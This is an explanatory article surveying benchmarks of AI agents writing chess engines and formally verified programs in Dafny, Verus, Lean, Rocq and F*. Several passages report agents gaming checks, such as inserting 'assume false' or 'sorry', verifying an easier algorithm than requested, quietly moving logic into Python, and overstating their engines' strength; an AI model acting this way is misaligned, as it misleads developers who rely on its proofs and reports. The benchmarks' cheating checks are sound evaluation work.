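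The agents produced at least one working chess engine in every language. Acher and Jézéquel found no earlier open-source engine of similar scope in Lean, Rocq or Why3, so the agents had nothing comparable to copy in those languages, though they had plenty of chess programs in other languages to learn from. The engines used the same basic algorithms, adapted to each language. This kind of transfer makes a shortage of training text less serious.

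The table shows eight of the 34 engines. The costs assume that both companies charge $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Elo measures playing strength, and a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four.

| Language | Agent | Prompts from the developer | Cost | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 3 | $2 | 2096 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 55 | $103 | 1989 |
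| Python | Codex | 10 | $40 | 1616 |
| Rocq | Claude Code | 4 | $1 | 1499 |
| C | Codex | 4 | $22 | 1402 |
| COBOL | Codex | 24 | $474 | 1365 |
| Lean | Codex | 21 | $175 | 1271 |
| Why3 | Codex | 9 | $33 | 1210 |

Among engines with a recorded cost, the one in Rocq was the cheapest, and the one in Lean cost more than any that the agents built from scratch in a mainstream language. Each of these two proof assistants had only one session, and the agents were different, so nobody can tell whether Lean is harder for agents or its session just went badly. Results also varied widely within a single language. Codex's Java engine, which cost $31, scored almost 600 points less than Claude Code's.

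Elo is also a poor measure of how well an agent writes a language, because a faster program can look further ahead. When Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL, the Rust version scored 1922 and the COBOL version 1404. Both used the same design, and Acher and Jézéquel attribute the gap to COBOL's slower execution. Given how speed affects Elo, the Rocq engine did well to match one of the Python engines and score slightly above both C engines, although the margins of error are wide.

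The quality of the feedback may matter more than the language. Most agents overestimated the strength of their own engines, typically because they played too few games at too fast a pace, and some stopped improving them too early as a result. Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one C engine with a properly calibrated set of opponents. Its rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30, a gain larger than the gap between the Lean engine and either C engine. This was a single trial, but it is encouraging for verifiable languages, since a verifier gives an agent much more reliable feedback than a handful of fast games. The ratings do not, however, depend on whether an agent proved anything about its engine.

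Some agents also fell back on a more familiar language. When the developer asked for a chess engine in CSS, the language for styling web pages, early drafts by Codex used an existing Python chess library to choose the moves and CSS only to draw the board. Codex's Brainfuck engine also kept part of its logic in Python, whereas Claude Code kept all the chess decisions in Brainfuck even after the developer raised the possibility of moving them to Python. A developer who asks for a program in Lean should therefore check that the main logic is in Lean, because a theorem about a thin Lean wrapper would not cover the Python behind it.

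### What rarity costs, and for which models

With a strong model, using a moderately rare language adds seconds and cents to each problem. The median GPT-5.5 run on a contest problem took 27 seconds in OCaml and 18 in Python, and the median Sonnet run took 38 and 29. The 400 GPT-5.5 runs cost about $100, or 25 cents each, so a 30% surcharge is less than ten cents a problem. That adds up for a company with a large token bill, but it would pay the same surcharge for Java with GPT-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the penalty for their customers has more likely shrunk than grown.

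People who use small models, perhaps to run them on their own machines, face a more serious problem. In OCaml, Gemma took 240 seconds instead of 153 and solved far fewer problems, and Qwen took 63 seconds instead of 25. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved 99 of the 100 OCaml problems, so open weights are not the cause. The performance of the weaker commercial models, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, fell sharply in three of the four esoteric languages.

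Dafny, Lean and Verus are rarer than OCaml, so these figures may be too optimistic for them. But GPT-5.4's results in the esoteric languages and the working engines in Lean and Rocq suggest that the best agents can handle languages much rarer than OCaml. When a strong model fails at a task in Dafny or Lean, the proof is therefore a more likely cause than the language, though either could easily be the cause when a small model fails.

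## How well models write short verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In verified code generation, a model receives a specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In September 2025 the best models failed most of these tasks in Verus and Lean. By October 2026 a newer model had proved about a thousand contest programs correct in Lean. Much of the improvement came from better tools used with the models, so a shortage of training text is a less convincing explanation for the early failures.

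### One task from start to finish

Deleting the body of the Dafny method `Largest` and keeping only its specification turns it into a test task. Suppose the model writes the right loop but omits the invariant that `best` equals some element seen so far. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the `exists` postcondition and gives the line number. The test software sends this message back to the model with the failed program. The model adds the invariant, and Dafny accepts the result.

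On most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues allowed each model a first answer and up to four repairs. Their software also checked for cheating. In Dafny, a model could write `assume false`, which makes everything after it provable because anything follows from a contradiction. In Lean, it could leave the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be.

A Lean task has two gaps, one for the function and one for the proof, and the choice of function affects how hard the proof is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, illustrate this with the same problem, finding the largest element of a non-empty list. They compare two versions, roughly like these:

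```lean
-- Version A: follows the structure of the list
def listMaxA : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | [x] => x
  | x :: y :: t => max x (listMaxA (y :: t))

-- Version B: carries a running maximum through the list
def listMaxB : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => xs.foldl max x
```

Version A needs only a simple induction, which assumes that the function is right for the list without its first element.

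The same induction fails for version B. Version B starts with the first element as the running maximum, but the maximum may change after one step. The induction hypothesis covers only runs that start from the list's first element, so it no longer applies. The model has to find and prove a more general lemma that covers every starting value, then apply it to the original problem. The specification doesn't suggest this lemma. Version B is shorter and arguably better Lean style, so a model that works out the proof only after writing the program can easily choose it and get stuck.

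### Results from September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They started from existing verification tasks, programming exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. They used language models to translate many of the specifications from one language to another. They then removed tasks that failed quality checks, set aside 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, and tested nine general-purpose models on the rest.

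| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main comparison | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, which allows at least 45 attempts per task. A developer with access to one model would have seen success rates closer to those in the last row.

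The models had little trouble writing programs but mostly failed at the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues tried adding an English description of the task to the formal specification on only one set of tasks, and it made no significant difference there.

These figures are a poor basis for comparing languages, because the tasks differ. About a quarter of the Lean tasks came from NumPy's documentation and relied on the then-new `mvcgen`, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Excluding these tasks raises the combined Lean score from 27% to about 33%.

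Bursuc and colleagues also found bad specifications when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Because they sampled only successes, this check could not find specifications that no program can satisfy.

On the tasks taken from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, at least one model solved 93% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean. Faulty specifications may have lowered the Lean score considerably. The Lean versions came from a test set called CLEVER, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) later found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 21 tasks, the specification writers had misread the English description. In 15, they had written "the input is valid and the output is right"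 instead of "if the input is valid, the output is right", which no program can satisfy when the input is invalid. In two other tasks, a correct solution depended on an open mathematical conjecture, one of them the Collatz conjecture. Still, nearly half of the tasks were sound, so bad specifications can't be the only reason for the 8% score.

Bursuc and colleagues also reran DafnyBench, an older and easier test. Its 782 tasks are existing Dafny programs from which the test's creators deleted the invariants and assertions but not the specifications. The model only has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. In June 2024 the best score was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. A little over a year later Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%, and the tested models together solved 96% of the tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this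 as progress on localized repair, a narrower skill than writing a verified program from scratch. Many of the original files were public on GitHub, so newer models may have seen some of the answers.

Scores on DafnyBench also depend heavily on how many tries a model gets. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 restored enough hints in 55% of the programs on a single attempt, but in 89% when it could read Dafny's error messages and try again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 69% to 93%. A low score from a single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a coding agent can do in the same language.

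### The same 77 algorithms in three languages

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, ICML, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, including heaps, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Many of these are much harder to verify than `Largest`, because their correctness depends on a property of a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, for example, every path from the root to a leaf must pass through the same number of black nodes. Proving that one rearrangement keeps the elements in order is fairly easy, but proving that a complete insertion preserves the balance of the whole tree is hard.

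A second language model then judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm and had not cheated. A specification of sorting allows any correct sorting method, so a model could otherwise pass by verifying bubble sort when the task called for merge sort. Each cell in the table gives the percentage that the verifier accepted, followed by the percentage that also passed the judge.

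| Model | Budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 run, 15 repair rounds | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 run, 8 repair rounds | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 10 runs, 15 repair rounds each | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

All three models did clearly better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean, while the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. With only 77 problems, each one changes a model's score by 1.3 percentage points. Gemini solved six problems in Lean, and Codex solved nine each in Lean and Verus.

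The types of error also differed by language. Zhao and colleagues classified Gemini's errors in each repair round. They counted any program with a syntax or type error under that error, even if its proof was also wrong.

In Dafny, syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within the first few rounds. In most of the remaining failures, Dafny could parse and type-check the program but not verify it, so the model could work on the invariants and the logic.

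In Verus, many attempts still had syntax or type errors after 15 rounds. Verus code must satisfy Rust's strict rules and the extra rules Verus adds for specifications and proofs. If a model can't fix these errors, Verus may never check whether its approach to the proof works.

In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that do not exist, an easy mistake with a library as large as Mathlib. Even when the lemmas were real, it often failed to combine them into a proof.

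Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled between its first answer and the last round of repair. GPT-OSS stopped improving after about three rounds, and when Zhao and colleagues held the total number of answers constant, long chains of repairs did no better than fresh attempts. Error messages can make up for a lack of training text only if the model can use them to correct its answers.

### How many attempts a success takes

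It is tempting to turn these scores into a number of attempts. If every run succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier runs, the expected number of runs until the first success is:

```
1·p + 2·(1 − p)·p + 3·(1 − p)²·p + ... = 1/p
```

For Gemini 3 Flash, this gives about 2.5 runs in Dafny, 4 in Verus and 13 in Lean, where each run may include 15 rounds of repair. For GPT-5.3 Codex, it gives about 2.3 in Dafny and 8.6 in both Verus and Lean.

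The results for GPT-OSS show that these estimates are far too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues reported its average score for one run, *p*, and the share of problems it solved at least once in ten runs. If the runs were independent and all problems were equally hard, that share would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| | Average for one run | Predicted for ten runs | Actual for ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 13.5% | 77% | 28.6% |
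| Verus | 7.0% | 52% | 10.4% |
| Lean | 7.0% | 52% | 14.3% |

The prediction fails mainly because some problems are much harder than others. If a model solves one problem 80% of the time and another never, its average score is 40%, which suggests 2.5 runs per success. But the first problem takes 1.25 runs on average, and the second will never be solved. Repeated runs of the same model also share the same gaps in knowledge, so they tend to fail in similar ways.

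Switching to a different model is of limited help because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on Dafny tasks, and 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. If the models had failed independently, the share would have been 99.9%.

### Does scarce training text explain the ranking?

Public collections contain far more Lean than Dafny, yet models did much worse in Lean. The total amount of text therefore can't explain the ranking, but a shortage of Lean proofs about programs could still matter. Most of the Lean text is mathematics, which Bursuc and colleagues think is the main reason for the low Lean scores.

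The same specification also takes more work to prove in some languages than in others. Dafny's SMT solver finds most proof steps itself, whereas a Lean proof has to supply many of them, often by naming the right lemma. Bursuc and colleagues add that a person writing Lean sees what is left to prove after every step, while their models received this information only five times per task. The specifications in AlgoVeri may put Lean at a further disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues accepted some that are unnatural in Lean to keep the meaning identical in all three languages.

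Verus and Dafny both use an SMT solver, so automation explains the gap between them less easily. Scarce training data is most plausible as an explanation in this comparison. Both teams list the small amount of Verus text among their explanations, and persistent syntax errors are consistent with a model having seen little of a language.

But Verus also requires more from the programmer. Dafny's integers have no maximum size, and its memory management is automatic. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so a function that adds two 32-bit numbers needs a proof that the sum fits into 32 bits. The programmer must also follow Rust's memory ownership rules. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus uses different types in specifications and in running code, and that models often confuse them. Neither team tried to separate these causes by training models on different amounts of Verus text.

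*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with Verus specifications and proofs. Models got a single attempt at each step. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct Rust program from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, but when it was given a correct program and specification, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for only 13.8%. This gap fits both explanations, since proofs are harder to write than programs and models have also rarely seen Verus's proof annotations.

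### The same Lean tasks with better tools

A cleaner test keeps the same model, and therefore the same training text, and changes only the conditions it works under. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) did this with 423 of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues used, leaving out the sets with less reliable specifications.

Yao first ran current models in the original setup, with five attempts and no reasoning before the answer. Yao then made three changes at once, letting the models reason before answering, see the whole history of their attempts, and search Mathlib for lemmas. A call in the table is one turn, in which the model can search or submit a solution.

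| Model | Original setup | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 14.2% | 24.6% |

GPT-5.4 went from solving a quarter of the tasks to nearly all of them, without any more training on Lean. Extra feedback from Lean can't explain the first part of this gain, because with ten calls GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 solutions per task, fewer than the five the original setup allowed. Most of its calls were searches, about five for every submission. This suggests that finding lemmas was a large part of the difficulty, as do the invented names in AlgoVeri. But Yao made all three changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

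More calls helped GPT-5.4 most on the hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers. It solved 19% of those with 10 calls, 32% with 20 and 68% with 30. The smaller models hardly improved on these tasks. As with OCaml and the esoteric languages, weaker models got much less out of the same tools.

Li and colleagues tested four commercial models on AlgoVeri and on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Each model worked as an agent with Lean tools and a limit of $30 and three hours per task. The researchers' method, P³, tells the agent to plan the program and the proof together before writing either. To find the largest element of a list, for example, the agent would sketch two versions, notice that one needs an extra lemma, and choose the other.

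| Model | Verina, plain agent | Verina, P³ | AlgoVeri, plain agent | AlgoVeri, P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 36.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.3% | 72.0% | 33.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 48.1% |

Planning helps, but even the plain agents solved at least a third of AlgoVeri in Lean, where Gemini 3 Flash had solved 7.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex 11.7%. The new Lean scores are about as high as those two models' Dafny scores. Newer models with larger budgets would probably do better in Dafny too, so this doesn't mean that Lean has caught up with Dafny.

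These Verina scores are lower than those in Yao's study, where GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from a stricter test. Li and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes satisfied a specification with an impractical program, such as one whose running time grows exponentially, so they also required a particular algorithm or a reasonable running time.

CLEVER's scores have risen as well. In the original evaluation, which used older models and allowed only ten minutes per task, the best system wrote a program and proved it correct for 14 of the 161 tasks. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did so for 105 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 104. GPT-5.4 solved 72 of the 78 tasks where the audit found nothing wrong, Opus solved 70, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved 53.

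### A thousand contest problems

The largest jump came in October 2026. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the 1,007 problems then in Xie and colleagues' collection and translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, producing 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, proved all of them. Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes and cost less than $1.20, and Lean accepted 71% at the first official check.

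One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program moves digits one at a time from the end of one variable, `cur`, to the end of another, `res`. For the number 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof needs an invariant, and Opus found a good one, that finishing the reversal from any of these pairs gives the same answer. It wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in about two minutes. People who had already verified the same program in Verus used essentially the same invariant, which Opus had not been shown.

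Serbanuta and colleagues then gave ten of the theorems to nine models, at several levels of reasoning effort. A selection:

| Model | Proved at medium effort | Proved at maximum effort | Cost per proof at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 9 | none proved |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.40 |
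| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | none proved |

Version 4.5 of Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, proved none of the ten theorems, and the next version, 5.5, proved all ten. Rare languages had previously hurt small models most. Ten theorems are a small sample, but the cheap models also did well on the full set of 1,325. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the rest. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone.

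A proof costs 40 cents to $1.43, so price is no longer much of a reason to avoid proofs for small programs. The proof may still cost several times as much as the program, since GPT-5.5 runs on contest problems in ordinary languages cost about 25 cents each.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier, and their result covers only proof writing, because they gave the agents finished programs and specifications. The guarantee also depends on the translation from Rust to Lean being correct. The team ran the translated programs for 105 of the problems on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the Rust originals. They checked 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's tests, had an agent review the other 349, and found no errors.

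Serbanuta and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 write Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved all but one. Five months earlier, GPT-5.5 had solved 13.8% of the full set on a single attempt. The reference proofs were already public, so Opus may have seen some of them in training. Even so, a score this high makes it unlikely that the small amount of existing Verus code still prevents the best models from verifying short programs.

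### Verified programs that are wrong or too slow

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that programs are correct if their specifications are empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that solves Python exercises by first writing them in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs for the HumanEval exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had only proved properties such as termination and the absence of run-time errors. The system's prompt did not include an instruction to write postconditions.

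Postconditions written by a model are better than none but can still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes the specification and others write the program and the proof. Of its verified Rust programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Models are worse at writing specifications than at ordinary coding. On a single attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57% of the contest problems that Xie and colleagues collected. Proof scores alone therefore overstate how well an assistant would do for someone who starts with only an English description.

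When the specification is good, the remaining problem is often speed. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and checked the specifications with a language model, the verifier and some manual review. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt. Their agent, which was allowed 20 attempts, solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

They then compiled the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the slowness comes from the Python code that Dafny generates, but the specifications also allowed slow algorithms, and the agents had chosen some that were easier to verify. A developer who wants a verified program to be fast has to ask for speed separately and test for it.

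## How well agents prove whole projects, including in Rocq and F*

The specification of `Largest` mentions only arrays and integers. In an operating system or a compiler, a function's specification mentions types and functions that exist only in that project, and those depend on others. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these dependencies for 500 theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects. The average theorem depended, directly or indirectly, on 38 of its project's own definitions and lemmas, compared with three in Verina, one of the sets of short Lean tasks.

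Because proofs share definitions, changing one function can break proofs in files that nobody touched. Someone has to choose definitions that keep the proofs manageable and decide which facts to prove once and reuse. The right invariant can also be harder to find than in a single loop. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, and the specification requires that it never equals 7. This is true, but a step-by-step proof fails if it assumes only that the counter isn't 7, because the counter might be 5 and the next step would make it 7. The proof needs a stronger claim, such as that the counter is always even. In a distributed system, the stronger claim may have to cover every machine and every message in transit.

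Most tests leave little of this design work to the model. In these tests, the model gets a finished project with one proof deleted and has to write a new one. The definitions stay in place, and the statements of any helper lemmas usually do too.

### One proof at a time in Rust and Lean projects

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 such tasks from eight Rust systems verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a distributed key-value store. Each task is a single file with everything the function depends on, so the model doesn't have to search the project. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a general-purpose coding agent, proved 94% of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 proved 81%, GPT-5 50% and o4-mini 17%.

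Memorisation doesn't explain these scores. Opus proved 93% of the tasks from one of the systems, the Atmosphere operating system, which was not yet public when the experiments began.

Sonnet 4.5 also completed 33 proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished. Some of the lemmas were false as written. One was that removing the first element of any non-empty list leaves a list that doesn't contain that value. After several failed proofs, Sonnet produced the counterexample `[1, 1]` and proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates. The developers confirmed this correction and four others.

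The human proofs for 460 of the 849 tasks used helper lemmas. Yang and colleagues reran these tasks without the lemmas, so the model had to find the intermediate steps itself.

| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 460 tasks, lemma statements supplied | 71% | 92% |
| The same 460 tasks, lemmas removed | 57% | 87% |
| 58 of these from the hardest project, lemmas removed | 19% | 41% |

Opus could usually find the steps, but tasks without the lemmas cost an average of $52, compared with about $14 across the full set of 849 tasks. The hardest project is a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of machines. Its human-written proofs rely on long chains of lemmas and on strengthened invariants like the one about the even counter. Tasks in that project cost an average of $96, including one failed attempt that cost more than $500.

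Searching a real repository adds to the cost. In a small pilot, Sonnet 4.5 proved three tasks inside the key-value store's original repository at 2.2 times the single-file cost. It had also solved one Atmosphere task as a single file, but in the repository it hit a usage limit after an hour and more than $40.

*Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) introduced RVBench, a set of 755 tasks kept within their original four Verus projects. Of these, 673 need proofs from elsewhere in the project. Zhong and Si's system looks up related code and adds it to the prompt. With GPT-4o, it solved fewer than 20% of tasks from such projects, according to Yang and colleagues. *KVerus*, a later system that also tracks how a project's lemmas depend on each other, proved 183 of 359 repository tasks, or 51%. The two systems were tested on different tasks,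 so their scores don't measure progress precisely.

The scores in Lean look much worse. In VeriSoftBench, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41% of the theorems when Xin and colleagues gave it the definitions and lemmas the human proof needed, and 35% when they gave it as much of the repository as would fit. Opus 4.5 scored 31% and 23% in the same two settings, far below its 94% in Verus.

People have to write more of the proof themselves in Lean, but the test setup probably explains much of this gap. The models had eight attempts with up to three repairs each, and could neither search the project nor run Lean on demand. On short Lean tasks, GPT-5.4's score had risen from 25% to 95% when Yao gave it a search tool, more steps and time to reason. Gemini's score on a subset of 100 theorems also rose, from 41% to 65%, when it could see the lemmas stated earlier in the same file.

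VeriSoftBench also gives some evidence on whether Lean's large stock of mathematics helps with proofs about software. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model specialised in Lean proofs, solved fewer than 6% of the theorems. Xin and colleagues list the model's mathematical training as a possible reason, along with the small number of attempts and the long chains of definitions.

### Rocq

The off-the-shelf coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, has proved every lemma in the core of Iris (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). Iris is a large and difficult Rocq library for proving that concurrent programs use shared memory correctly. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove.

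The researchers deleted the proofs but kept the statements, and they cut the agent off from the internet and the project's history. A program checked each attempt with Rocq and, if it failed, returned the error and the unproved goal, allowing up to 30 retries. Opus proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma.

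The same setup proved all 217 lemmas tested from RustBelt, a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library. It also proved all 318 in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

Iris has been public for years, so Opus had probably seen many of the original proofs, but Kan and colleagues point out that Opus's nontrivial proofs differ from the originals. Opus also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean, though the Rocq versions may have helped. In every case, people had already chosen the definitions and broken the theory into lemmas that build on each other.

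*RAIN* provides a better check on memorisation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 theorems from the collection of Rocq projects used for *Rango* and let each agent try every theorem ten times.

| Agent and model | Successful tries |
|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 94.7% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 85.7% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Flash | 24.2% |

They then took 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project first published a month after the DeepSeek model's release. Claude Code with DeepSeek succeeded in 88.4% of tries, so it evidently didn't need to have seen the proofs beforehand. Tries on the original set were also cheap, costing about 3 cents each with DeepSeek and 62 cents with GPT-5.4. But most of these theorems are fairly easy. In the original set, 89 of the 100 have human proofs of at most 30 steps.

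Zhou and colleagues also built their own agent. At each error, it shows the model the unproved goal and the available facts, which Rocq's command-line errors often leave out. With DeepSeek, this agent succeeded in 89.8% of tries at about half of Claude Code's cost, so the better feedback reduced cost more than it raised the success rate.

Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCoder*, report a lower score on a different kind of task, proving 280 Rocq statements that verification tools had generated from C programs. They ran their agent with two models, and its best configuration proved 60% of the statements, compared with 47% for an earlier agent. The maximum possible score is unknown because 200 of the statements have no reference proof and some may be false.

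### F*

The evidence for F* is older. In F*, a lemma can be a function whose type states what it proves. This one proves that joining two lists adds up the number of times `x` occurs in each:

```fstar
let rec append_count (#a:eqtype) (l m:list a) (x:a)
  : Lemma (count x (append l m) = count x l + count x m)
  = match l with
    | [] -> ()
    | hd :: tl -> append_count tl m x
```

The last three lines are a proof by induction. The recursive call gives the result for the shorter list, and the SMT solver does the arithmetic. *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* turns definitions like this into test tasks. The model receives the type, here the first two lines, and must write a body that F* accepts. The same format covers ordinary functions, such as a sorting function whose type requires a sorted result.

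*What's in a Proof?* (2025) describes a system of two agents modelled on how experts work in F*. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, plans the specifications, helper functions and lemmas. The other uses the language manual to turn the plan into valid F*. The baseline was o4-mini without this structure. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model for F* and compared it with GPT-4o.

None of these studies tests a model from 2026. Current agents may do well in F*, because it relies on the same kind of solver as Verus and has more public code, but this is a guess based on results in other languages.

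### Building and proving a whole project

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 complete Lean projects with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. Thirteen are translations of verified Dafny, Verus and Rocq projects, and 30 are translations of Python code, including libraries for RSA encryption and handling IP addresses. No Lean solutions were public, so the agents could not have memorised them.

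The researchers fixed in advance the data types, the inputs and outputs of each function, and the specifications. In code-and-proof mode, the agents wrote every function and proved every specification, while in proof-only mode they were given the functions and wrote only the proofs. The agents could edit files and run Lean, and had 90 minutes per project.

A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Otherwise, an agent that wrote the faulty version of `Largest`, which satisfies one of its two postconditions, could get half credit for a wrong program. In proof-only mode, the function is already written, so the rule mainly stops easy specifications from inflating the score.

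| Agent | Projects solved, code and proof | Projects solved, proof only | Specifications proved, code and proof | Specifications proved, proof only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 | 87% | 86% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 60% | 73% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47% | 46% |

No agent solved ten of the projects in either mode.

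The best agent's score of 27 is much higher than it would be if its failures were scattered at random. At a success rate of 87% per specification, the chance of proving all 63 specifications in an average project would be 0.87⁶³, or about 1 in 6,500. But many projects have no failures, while others have a group of related specifications that the agent can't prove.

The clearest example is `piggybank`, a small blockchain program. Every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed the same six, in both modes. The 17 concern a single call, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount fails, while the six concern every state that the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that stays true from one state to the next. Retrying the same proof doesn't help if the agent never finds that invariant.

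Successful agents built libraries of lemmas. In the 82 solved runs, helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text, and in 80 of those runs at least two specifications shared a helper lemma. Other agents most often failed to prove the specifications that needed long chains of lemmas.

The time limit explains some of the differences between agents. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs after 90 minutes, and had not started most of the specifications they missed. Reasoning effort mattered more. In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 solved 2 projects at medium effort and 27 at extra-high effort, which cost about three times as much in total. Extra-high effort cost about $67 per project on average, although Ye and colleagues had to estimate much of the spending. The low scores in the table are therefore poor evidence of what these models could do with a larger budget.

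#### Choosing the program to suit the proof

Writing the functions themselves helped agents when it let them choose a simpler algorithm. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. In proof-only mode, the supplied program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but complicated, and every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications. In code-and-proof mode, three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. That program is correct but impractical, because with 20 workers and 20 jobs it has to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

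The same freedom also caused failures. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications in a data-compression project when it was given the functions. When it had to write them, it left three unfinished, the project didn't compile, and it scored zero. Agents also rarely changed a function after writing it, even when a different version would have made a proof easy. Opus returned to one lemma in 16 files, trying to prove that its own function matched a supplied one. Rewriting its function to be identical to the supplied one would have made the proof trivial.

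#### Cheating and faulty specifications

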